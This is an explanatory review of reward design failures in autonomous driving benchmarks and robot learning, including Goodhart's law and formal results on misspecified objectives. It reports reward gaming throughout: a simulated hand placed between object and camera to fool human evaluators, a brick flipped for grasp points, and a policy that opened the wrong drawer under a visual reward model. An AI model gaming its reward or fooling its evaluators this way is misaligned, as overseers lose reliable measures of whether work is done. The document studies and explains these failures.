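In nuPlan, each drive lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early had no more reward to lose. Cars became aggressive, so Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every step without a serious violation and gave it 60% of the total weight. With this bonus, a parked car scores 60 points and a car that crashes halfway scores about 50, so parking correctly ranks above crashing. But a completed drive scores 100, so driving still has a higher expected score than parking unless the chance of crashing halfway exceeds 79%.

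### Randomising the weights instead of choosing them

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing weights before training. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, uses self-play, in which one neural network controls every road user and learns from all of them. Training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

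The paper calls its reward minimalistic, but the reward has nine terms. A car earns points for reaching its waypoints, keeping to its lane and moving forward. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh manoeuvres, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light and time spent moving. At the start of each drive, every road user gets its own random weights for most of these terms.

| Behaviour | Range of penalties |
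|---|---|
| Collision | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at red | 0 to 1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit | 0 to 0.1 per step |

Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point, so some drivers have little reason to stop at red lights. The network receives the reward weights of the vehicle it controls but not those of the others. It therefore learns a range of driving styles and how to cope with reckless drivers nearby. A designer can later make the car more cautious by changing its reward weights, without retraining the network.

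Somebody still has to choose those numbers before the car drives. For their longest safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision weight to its maximum of 3. A crash at 10 metres per second then loses the car 4 points, so trying for a single remaining waypoint scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the chance of crashing is below 20%. Yet with these settings the simulated cars averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. A reward that penalises crashes so lightly relative to progress still produced few crashes where a safe route existed, although all the other cars in that test had cautious settings too.

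The same network then took three outside benchmarks without further training. The CARLA row averages three sets of routes.

| Benchmark | Previous best | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CARLA | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The benchmarks were not entirely new to the network. It trained on stretched and flipped versions of CARLA's own maps, and the team devised the combined Waymax score itself. Waymax is a simulator based on Waymo's recordings. Its route data were not public, so the network received the recorded driver's final position as one of its goals, which Jaeger and colleagues note can reveal which lane the human chose. The nuPlan result has neither problem.

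*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW with public software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting cars did not perform as well as GIGAFLOW's. The team had changed the training process, so this was not a strict replication, but it suggests that GIGAFLOW's performance depends on more than the reward.

GIGAFLOW's success is evidence against the idea that rewards fail because they have many terms. Its reward has more terms than the three that Jaeger and colleagues blame in Roach. The difference may be that Roach's rules specify the car's speed and position at each moment, while most of GIGAFLOW's terms describe outcomes. Randomising the reward weights may also prevent the network from learning behaviour that suits only one combination of weights.

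### A rule-based planner near the top of nuPlan

PDM-Closed, a version of the Predictive Driver Model, was the planner that learned methods had to beat on nuPlan. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) built it on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for following the middle of the lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed combines several target speeds with several sideways offsets to produce candidate trajectories. Choosing among them raised the nuPlan score from IDM's 76–77 to 92–93. A preliminary version of a related planner with an added learned component won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

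The nuPlan score has the same structure as the NAVSIM score but adds a term for the speed limit:

score = 100 × M × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

T, P and C again stand for time to collision, progress and comfort, and S stands for compliance with the speed limit. M is the product of the results for at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and not getting stuck.

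PDM-Closed ranks its candidate paths with a similar formula, which gives it a built-in advantage on this benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues gave CaRL the same advantage by replacing three of its multiplied penalties with added terms in nuPlan's 5:5:4:2 ratio, and they also doubled the training. The table shows scores in traffic that reacts to the car.

| Planner | nuPlan score |
|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 |
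| CaRL, original reward | 90.6 |
| CaRL, reward matched to nuPlan | 93.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 |

Here the reward with more added terms did better, though the extra training may account for part of the gain. In early tests on CARLA, the same reward made the driving worse. A car that never moves earns all the points for time to collision, speed and comfort, which make up 11 of the 16 available. In nuPlan, each clip starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, so a policy early in training is less likely to learn to stay still.

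Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that the nuPlan score also ignores red lights. Under its formula, a car that brakes too sharply for a red light loses the two comfort points, or 12.5% of the maximum, while a car that drives through without hitting anything loses nothing.

### Rarer situations

PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, yet its nuPlan score was close to perfect. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, took this as a sign that nuPlan mostly covers basic driving. They built interPlan, a set of 80 harder situations, by adding traffic cones, parked cars, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, or by moving the destination so that the car has to change lanes. On interPlan, PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42. The table compares PDM-Closed with plain IDM.

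| Situation | PDM-Closed | IDM |
|---|---|---|
| Edging round a parked car | 74 | 0 |
| Changing lanes | 62 | 61 |
| Jaywalkers | 48 | 66 |
| Construction zone | 18 | 0 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 | 0 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 |
| **All 80 situations** | **42** | **31** |

The fall from 92 to 42 is partly due to a change in scoring. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle now scores zero, and lane changes on the way to the goal count towards the average. But the new rules are lenient in places: PDM-Closed never reached the correct lane in the lane-change tests, yet scored 62 on them because it drove smoothly and hit nothing.

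Most of the failures stem from the planner's candidate paths and have little to do with its weights. The paths all follow the same lane with a small sideways offset, so the cost function often has no path round a crashed car to choose. Hallgarten and colleagues tested this indirectly by having a language model pick a manoeuvre, such as merging left or overtaking, and leaving the details to PDM-Closed. The score rose to 53 with the best of three language models. The car reached the right lane in 43% of the lane-change scenes, up from none, but avoided collisions in only 87% of them, down from 100%.

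The jaywalker result is a better example of an elaborate specification doing worse than a simple one. PDM-Closed compares its candidate speeds over only the next two seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers 28 metres in that time, but it needs 32 metres to stop when braking at a moderate 3 m/s². In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within the two-second window. In another, the car swerved past the pedestrians at speed instead of stopping. Plain IDM, which has no candidates to compare, waited for them to cross.

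The learned planners in the same test did no better. DTPP, which combines sampled paths with a learned cost function, fell from 73 to 25, though it got past some accident sites by changing lanes early. GameFormer, which learns to predict and plan together, fell from 75 to 11. All of these planners had learned from ordinary nuPlan driving, so interPlan shows that both written rules and imitation of human drivers work badly in unfamiliar scenes. Neither Jaeger and colleagues nor Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported an interPlan score for their simpler training methods.

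### How much the benchmarks can settle

The standard nuPlan test has little room left for comparing good planners. PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 of 1,118 scenes, and Hallgarten and colleagues found that the simulation was at fault in 28 of them, such as when a car began off the road or a simulated driver ran a red light. Similarly, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed none of GIGAFLOW's 15 nuPlan collisions to its driving. A lead of one or two points may therefore depend on how a planner copes with the simulator's faults.

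Training scale is also hard to separate from reward design. GIGAFLOW was trained on about a trillion simulated steps and the nuPlan-matched version of CaRL on a billion, yet their scores differ by less than a point. Jaeger and colleagues estimate that the two used similar amounts of computation in total, because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster. The simulator is faster partly because it simplifies the world, and *TerraZero* (2026) criticises its synthetic maps and its use of one type of vehicle dynamics for every road user.

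These planners also didn't have to detect surrounding vehicles, because the simulator gave them each vehicle's position and speed. *Pictura* (2026) notes that few if any onboard sensors could supply such information. PDM-Closed received it too, so neither side of the comparison had an advantage, but the setup excludes the recognition errors that contributed to many of Waymo's recalls. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to simulated camera images, but its network learns by imitating a teacher instead of directly from a reward.

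A car trained only among copies of itself may also learn habits that confuse human drivers, which these benchmarks hardly measure. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars that maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. To address this, it adds another term to the reward, for driving as a model of human behaviour would.

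## Robots that met their reward without doing the task

Some cars trained on the Roach reward earned points by standing still, and robot arms and walking robots have failed in similar ways. Some of these robots earned reward without doing the task, while others scored badly because they never learned anything better or because they faced conditions missing from their training.

### A brick turned upside down

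Two well-known examples date from 2017. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had 150 time steps, or 7.5 seconds. It learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so the researchers also gave points for earlier stages, a method called reward shaping.

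| Stage | What the reward checked | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The gripper is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is on the second | 1 |

Popov and colleagues used a brick's height to judge whether a robot arm was holding it, reasoning that the brick could be 3 cm up only if the arm held it. In one version of the reward, the arm earned the grasping points by flipping the brick over. The researchers say only that they calculated the reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Later retellings place that point on the underside, which fits the behaviour. If a brick is 4 cm tall and lies upside down, its underside is 4 cm above the table, so it passes the test with nothing holding it.

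The fix was presumably to measure from a better point, although the paper doesn't state this explicitly. The final arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

In another failed version, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because the points for grasping stopped before the points for stacking began. Suppose 100 steps remain and placing the brick takes 10 steps without reward. Holding on earns 25 points and stacking earns 90, so the reward correctly favours stacking. But until the arm has completed a stack, it has only lost points when it lowered the brick. When every attempt started with both bricks on the table, the arm learned the full task only if it also earned points for moving the held brick towards the second one.

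Popov and colleagues also trained the arms without the intermediate rewards. They started each attempt partway through a successful stack performed by an already trained controller. A reward of 1 for a stack and 0 otherwise was then enough for every arm to learn the task within a million steps. This method requires a person or an earlier controller that can already do the task.

### A hand in front of the camera

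Christiano, Leike and colleagues avoided writing a reward by hand in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and software learned a reward function that explained the choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

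The evaluators saw a flat image with few clues to depth, so a hand in front of an object looked much like a hand around it. The learned reward could model their choices accurately and still reward the robot for placing its hand in front of the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, but the lines would not have helped with a trick that depended on something else the camera missed.

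This example is therefore weak evidence against hand-written rewards in particular. In the same post, a learned reward did better than a hand-written one at teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. The learned reward used about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The hand-written reward took two hours to write and produced a less elegant flip.

Neither publication reports how often the robots used these tricks, so they show that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

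### Ten terms for walking

A robot rewarded only for moving forward may learn violent, wasteful movements, so designers add penalties. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives the full reward function for a controller trained in simulation and run on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg.

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | Speed in m/s, counted up to 0.35 | +20 |
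| Sideways movement and turning | Squared speeds | −21 |
| Work | Joint torque times joint movement | −0.002 |
| Ground impact | Squared change in the forces on the feet | −0.02 |
| Smoothness | Squared change in joint torque | −0.001 |
| Action size | Squared size of the commanded joint positions | −0.07 |
| Joint speed | Squared speed of the joints | −0.002 |
| Tilt | Squared roll and pitch of the body | −1.5 |
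| Vertical movement | Squared vertical speed | −2 |
| Foot slip | Squared speed of feet touching the ground | −0.8 |

The forward term adds at most 20 × 0.35 = 7 points per step, and a motionless robot loses almost no points to penalties. If all 12 joints turn at 5 radians per second while the robot walks, the joint-speed penalty is 0.002 × 12 × 25 = 0.6 points. If a designer makes the penalty's weight 20 times larger to protect the motors, the penalty rises to 12 points and standing still scores higher than walking.

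The A1 controller learned to stay in place when Kumar and colleagues applied the penalties at full strength from the start. An untrained robot thrashes, so it incurs the penalties without moving forward. The researchers instead began with very small penalties and raised them gradually, as Knox and colleagues suggest for crash penalties. The finished robot walked, so the weights probably gave walking a higher reward than standing. If so, the earlier robot was stuck at an early stage of learning rather than exploiting a gap in the reward.

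### New ground and new robots

A robot like this uses its reward only during training. On new ground it applies what it has already learned, so a badly chosen weight can leave it with the wrong behavior. A robot climbing a 20-degree slope with its body parallel to the ground tilts by 0.35 radians. With the A1's weight of 1.5, it loses 0.18 points per step for that tilt. With a weight of 60, which might seem suitable for keeping the body level on a flat floor, it would lose 7.3 points per step, more than it can earn by moving forward.

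Kumar and colleagues kept one set of reward weights but varied the terrain, friction, payload and motor strength in simulation. They trained a second network to estimate such conditions from the last half second of movement. The real robot completed every trial on sand, mud, tall grass and hiking trails. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% of trials going down stairs on a trail. It had not trained on stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. Fixed reward weights can produce a robot that handles many changes in conditions if it can estimate those conditions. The failures on the stairs are not reward gaming, because a robot that falls stops earning reward for progress.

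Reward weights tuned for one robot can also fail on another. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, tuned a twelve-term reward for Raibo, a four-legged robot, and then used it to train a simulated Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has different legs. Anymal C followed speed commands poorly and held its hips at odd angles. A penalty for unusual joint positions had prevented this on Raibo, but it was too small compared with the other terms on Anymal C, because a heavier robot with different legs produces different forces and speeds.

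### Constraints in place of penalties

Kim and colleagues turned most of the penalties into constraints. They list earlier walking controllers with 6 to 14 reward terms, and report that tuning often takes several months. Their own reward has three terms, which favor following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly. Of their eleven constraints, six limit how often something undesirable happens, such as a part other than a foot touching the ground. The other five limit an average, such as the average speed at which the feet slide.

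They used this method in simulation to train six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing from 11 to 135 kg, and adjusted only one reward weight between robots. Anymal C now followed commands about as well as Raibo. The controllers also worked on two real robots, on stairs, slippery hills and loosely piled planks. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, 0.7% of joint readings were outside the permitted range of angles, and the limit was 2.5%.

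They also compared how much tuning penalties and constraints needed. A simulated robot moved forward but hit the ground with its body, slid its feet and ignored the intended gait. Fixing this with penalties took nine rounds of tuning. In one round, raising the penalty on sliding from 100 to 10,000 cut the sliding speed from 0.17 to 0.05 m/s but also cut the reward for forward speed from 0.96 to 0.78. Fixing it with constraints took three rounds, one per problem, and the final robot was slightly better on speed, sliding and gait. The same researchers tuned both by hand and often changed a penalty by a factor of 100, so a practised tuner or an automatic search might need fewer than nine rounds.

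Even with constraints, the researchers had to choose a good reward. At first, Raibo followed commands less accurately than with the twelve-term reward (an average error of 0.50, compared with 0.36). The researchers closed the gap by changing the formula for the speed reward and readjusting two weights.

The limits themselves still come mostly from people.

| Limit | Four-legged robots | Atlas (two-legged) |
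|---|---|---|
| Average sliding speed of the feet | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Least average lift of the feet | 5 or 7 cm | 15 cm |
| Greatest average foot height | 9 or 11 cm | 20 cm |
| Time with forbidden body contact | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Mismatch with the planned gait | 25% | 25% |

The limits on joint speed and torque can come straight from the robot's description file. For Atlas's hips, the researchers chose a range after watching online videos of the robot. To make another robot crawl under an obstacle, they changed its limits on body height and hip angle and retrained it.

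A limit in centimetres is easier to choose than a weight of 0.002, but it has the same weakness as other fixed thresholds. The limit on body contact allows 1.5 seconds per minute and counts a light brush against a step the same as a heavy blow of equal duration.

### A jammed waist and a raised arm

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes failures of both kinds in one simulated humanoid robot. When Bora removed a penalty on turning the waist for training on rough ground, the waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there at every step. The robot fell in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 5.3% for the corrected version, so an engineer who looked only at the training statistics would have chosen the robot with the jammed waist. Whether this counts as failure depends on the task, because the robot could walk but couldn't turn its torso. The final reward gives the waist a target angle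 to follow.

The same robot crept forward when told to stand still. Its reward at speed v was exp(−v²/0.25), so it still earned 85% of the maximum at 0.2 m/s. If stepping slightly forward makes balancing easier, the robot gains more reward than it loses by moving. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to 0.01–0.04 m/s.

A faulty check can hide a failure even when the reward isn't the problem. Bora's training program made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the ground, and its hip missed the target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees). But the hip was one of ten joints and missed for only about 30% of the motion, so it added about 0.03 radians to the average (1.03 × 0.3 / 10), and the robot passed every check. Bora recommends using the largest error instead, and testing whether the foot has left the ground.

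A version trained with its arms fixed failed for a different reason. When one arm was held out sideways, the robot tipped over within about two seconds because training had never included a raised arm. It gained nothing by falling, and a better reward would not have helped. Bora's solution was to move the arms during training and let the controller sense their positions.

All these results come from simulation and a single training seed, so they show how such failures arise but not how often.

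### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write the reward code. An early system, Eureka, had GPT-4 revise its rewards over many training runs. It reached human-expert level in 83% of 29 test environments, according to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026). This relied on trying many candidates, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate fails. *Text2Touch* (2025) used five language models to generate 2,000 candidate reward functions for training a robot hand. The selected rewards were simpler than the human-designed one, so language models don't always write long specifications.

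In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked several systems to write everything needed to train a simulated robot, with ten attempts at each task. The table shows how many attempts produced a robot that could do the task.

| System | Four-legged "Ant" walking | Humanoid walking | Arm lifting an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
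| The researchers' staged system | 9 | 4 | 4 |

Claude Code's programs ran without errors in nine of ten attempts at each of these tasks, but no robot learned the task. One reward it wrote for the humanoid multiplied the points for forward speed by scores for being upright and facing the right way. The reward also gave separate points for each of these and for body height, and subtracted points for hopping, sinking and falling.

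If each score runs from 0 to 1, a robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 points per step. A robot that takes a wobbly step at 0.5 m/s, with uprightness and heading scores of 0.5, earns about 1.8 before penalties. Steady walking at that speed would earn 3.9, but the robot has to get through the wobbly stage first. The A1 got stuck in the same way. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Je-Gal and colleagues found the fault by reading the code and did not retrain the robot with a shorter reward.

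*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour closer to reward gaming. Some of the simulated robots learned from rewards that GPT-5.5 had written or helped to specify, with no instruction about gait. These robots matched the commanded speed in every test and used little energy at most speeds. But at 0.3 m/s they bounced up and down, moving their legs rapidly in a bounding gait. The success measure checked only whether the average speed was within 15% of the command, and the researchers noticed the problem by watching the robots.

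When researchers prescribed a gait for each range of speeds, the robot trained on GPT-5.5's reward code failed in every run at 1.9 m/s and above. In another approach, the language model Qwen 3.6 proposed rules without numbers, and the researchers set the numbers from recordings of expert controllers. The robot trained this way succeeded at every speed, but it didn't use the prescribed gait at several of the lower speeds.

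### The wrong drawer on a real arm

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of reward gaming. It studies visual reward models, neural networks that use camera footage to score how well a robot has followed an instruction. The team trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from a model called Robometer. For comparison, they trained other copies using the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials per row of the table.

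| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer improved success but also nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures on the real arm. All the learning took place in simulation, and the wrong-drawer behaviour carried over to the real arm.

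Luo and colleagues detected the failures from the simulated positions of the drawers, which Robometer did not have access to. The usual checks would have missed them, because the success rate rose and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Most other failures were easy to tell from successes because the robot achieved very little.

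Training on a reward can make a type of failure more common even if the reward scores success higher. In the type of training that Luo and colleagues analyse, each outcome's new share is proportional to its old share multiplied by exp(score / β), where a smaller β lets training move further from the starting policy. Suppose successes, attempts on the wrong drawer and other failures make up 17%, 14% and 69% of attempts and score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, successes rise to about 35% and wrong-drawer attempts to about 23%, while the lower-scoring failures fall to about 42%.

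The researchers used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. The error rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. To correct this, they redrew each recording with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting place, so a robot that opens the wrong drawer appears to have done nothing. This is simple in a simulator, which tracks every object's position, but harder with an ordinary camera.

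Other experiments suggest that the problem is widespread when a robot learns from scratch using only a visual model's scores. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. With GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other existing models as the source of reward, robots learned fewer than 10 tasks, and they often found behaviour that the model wrongly scored as successful. With the paper's own model, they learned 24. A robot can fail a task without gaming its reward, so these totals don't show how often gaming occurred. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning to assemble a nut collected steadily higher scores without ever completing the task.

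Visual models make similar mistakes when they score real robots. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed.

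## Why proxies come apart from goals: proofs and experiments

The robot arm that flipped a brick over to earn points for grasping it is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. In the paper's basic model, a regulator can't observe the goal, so it measures something related and allows only states where the measurement reaches a threshold. A safety threshold has the same form, and all four variants have counterparts in driving.

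Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. Suppose a planner scores many paths for safety, and each score is the path's true safety plus an error, where both follow bell curves of equal width. A path that scores 3 points above the average is then only about 1.5 points safer than average, because on average half of the excess is error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no measure is exact. But a path with a higher score is still safer on average, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, since a system given the typical size of its errors can discount high scores.

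In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. One cause is a formula that is too simple. A car that takes one second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 3.6 metres to stop from 3 m/s. An engineer with data only from car parks might conclude that a car needs 1.2 metres of stopping distance for every 1 m/s of speed. At 30 m/s that rule gives 36 metres, but the car needs 86, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The other cause is a change in the system's behaviour. Turning the steering wheel further makes a car turn more sharply until the front tyres slide, after which turning it more has little effect.

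Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Careful drivers seldom brake hard because they notice hazards early, so infrequent hard braking is a good sign in a human driver. If a designer penalises hard braking in a self-driving car, the car will brake more gently but won't notice hazards any earlier. It may then hit something it could have stopped for.

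In adversarial Goodhart, someone else has a reason to distort the measure. Suppose a regulator compares test fleets by how often human supervisors take over. A company can improve its figure by telling supervisors to wait longer before intervening, or by keeping its cars on easy roads.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the distribution of the largest errors determines whether heavily optimising a proxy is merely useless or actually harmful. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large errors are not negligibly rare. Suppose a bug gives a perfect score to 1 path in 1,000, always a dangerous one, and no other path scores as high. A planner that compares 10 paths picks a dangerous one about 1% of the time. A planner that compares 1,000 paths does so 63% of the time, and one that compares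 10,000 does so almost always, because a larger search is more likely to include one of these paths.

### Leaving out something people value

An objective can measure everything it includes perfectly and still do harm because of what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved this for a simple model with the following assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
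- The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes.
- The attributes share limited resources, so at the limit, more of one requires less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor.
- The robot keeps improving its objective until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

If such a robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have reached its maximum score.

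Suppose the value of a drive is the square root of its progress plus the square root of its safety margin, and progress and margin can add up to at most 10. The planner's objective includes only progress.

| Progress | Safety margin | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The planner can raise progress from 1 to 6 without reducing the margin, so the drive improves. After that, each extra unit of progress uses up a unit of margin. The best possible drive has 5 units each of progress and margin, and a value of 4.47. A planner that stopped at 6 would therefore do almost as well as one with the right objective.

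The final value of 3.16 is still slightly above the starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the final value falls below any given level. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (technically, for any given value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a compact set). At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough lower limit.

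In the example, losing all the margin lowers the value by only the 2 points that the margin was worth. If value is instead the sum of the natural logarithms of progress and margin, the starting point is worth 1.4 and the state with 6 and 4 is worth 3.2. With progress at 9.99 and margin at 0.01, the value is −2.3, and it falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. The logarithmic sum is probably closer to how people value the last few centimetres between a car and a cyclist.

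The theorems describe prolonged optimisation in a world whose rules stay the same, but real planners often stop well short of the maximum score. For example, training the planner ReCogDrive on a score that ignored driving direction made it only slightly worse at driving in the correct direction. Valued outcomes also don't always conflict. A car that brakes early for a junction gives its passengers a smoother ride and keeps a larger safety margin.

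Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing any omitted attribute. In the example, this holds the margin at 4, so progress stops at 6 and the value stays at 4.45. For a single known attribute, an ordinary safety threshold has much the same effect. But this remedy requires the robot to protect everything the designer left out, including things nobody thought of.

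The other remedy is for people to keep revising the objective. At the starting point, extra progress adds value at a rate of 0.50 per unit and extra margin at a rate of 0.25, so progress is the better objective. With progress at 6 and margin at 4, the rates are 0.20 and 0.25, so the designer should switch the objective to margin. Repeated small corrections bring both progress and margin to 5. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Waymo's recalls are a real example of revising priorities, but they often came weeks or months after the first incidents.

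### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward can also fail because the robot meets something its designer never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it. That evidence is reliable only for the environment the designer had in mind.

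They assume that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the design environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the design environment. β measures the designer's skill, and a higher β makes poor rewards less likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

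The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The design environment was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test environment included 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. A robot that followed the written reward literally would drive across the lava if that was the shortest route.

Inverse reward design leaves the robot uncertain about lava but fairly confident about grass. A true reward that heavily penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in the design environment, so the written reward gives no evidence about which is correct.

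The robot also needs a rule for acting on this uncertainty. If a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, its average value is 0, and a robot that used the average would still take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample several plausible rewards and plan for the worst of them, so it treated lava as worth −10 and went around it.

The same method helped when two sensors disagreed. In the design environment, both sensors identified every type of ground correctly. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot went to the real target, on which both sensors agreed.

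In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 raw measurements for each square. It still avoided lava more often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. In driving, perception software also often classifies objects before the planner considers them, so doubt about the reward may not help if the software has already labelled a utility pole as harmless.

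The researchers note that this caution would also make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold, because gold is as new to it as lava. Similarly, a car designed with only dry roads in mind might refuse to cross a harmless puddle. In one variant, the robot tries to stay where it is when it is very uncertain, but stopping on a road can also cause problems, as the stationary Waymo cars did during San Francisco's power cut. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask the designer what to do, though an answer may not arrive in time.

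The method also assumes that one of the rewards the robot considers is close to the true one, and that the robot can solve many planning problems to compare them. Both assumptions are easier to meet on a small grid than on a city street. The researchers generated the faulty rewards themselves, and they call for studies of the mistakes human designers make.

### The merging experiment

Pan and colleagues studied how often faulty rewards do harm and how this changes as systems become more capable. They trained controllers on nine faulty rewards in four simulations and varied the size of the neural networks.

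| Simulation | Faulty rewards | Worse by the true measure | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin for diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the nine rewards included the right concerns but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these did harm. Another four measured the wrong quantity or left one out, and three of these did harm. The ninth measured traffic speed only near the merge and also did harm. Nine rewards are too few for a reliable comparison, but they suggest that measuring the wrong thing is a bigger problem than getting the weights slightly wrong.

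In the merging task described earlier, larger networks earned more reward for average speed by keeping a car waiting on the ramp. One stopped car can lower the average speed less than a merge that slows every car, even when the wait makes the average journey longer. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 cars average 23 metres per second and take 43 seconds to travel a kilometre. While it waits, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second, so the average speed is 23.8. Those 20 cars take 40 seconds to travel the kilometre, but if the ramp car waits five minutes before driving it, the average journey time rises to 54 seconds.

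Controllers switched abruptly to blocking the ramp above a certain network size, so an engineer who tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing a controller's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. On the average-speed task, their three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

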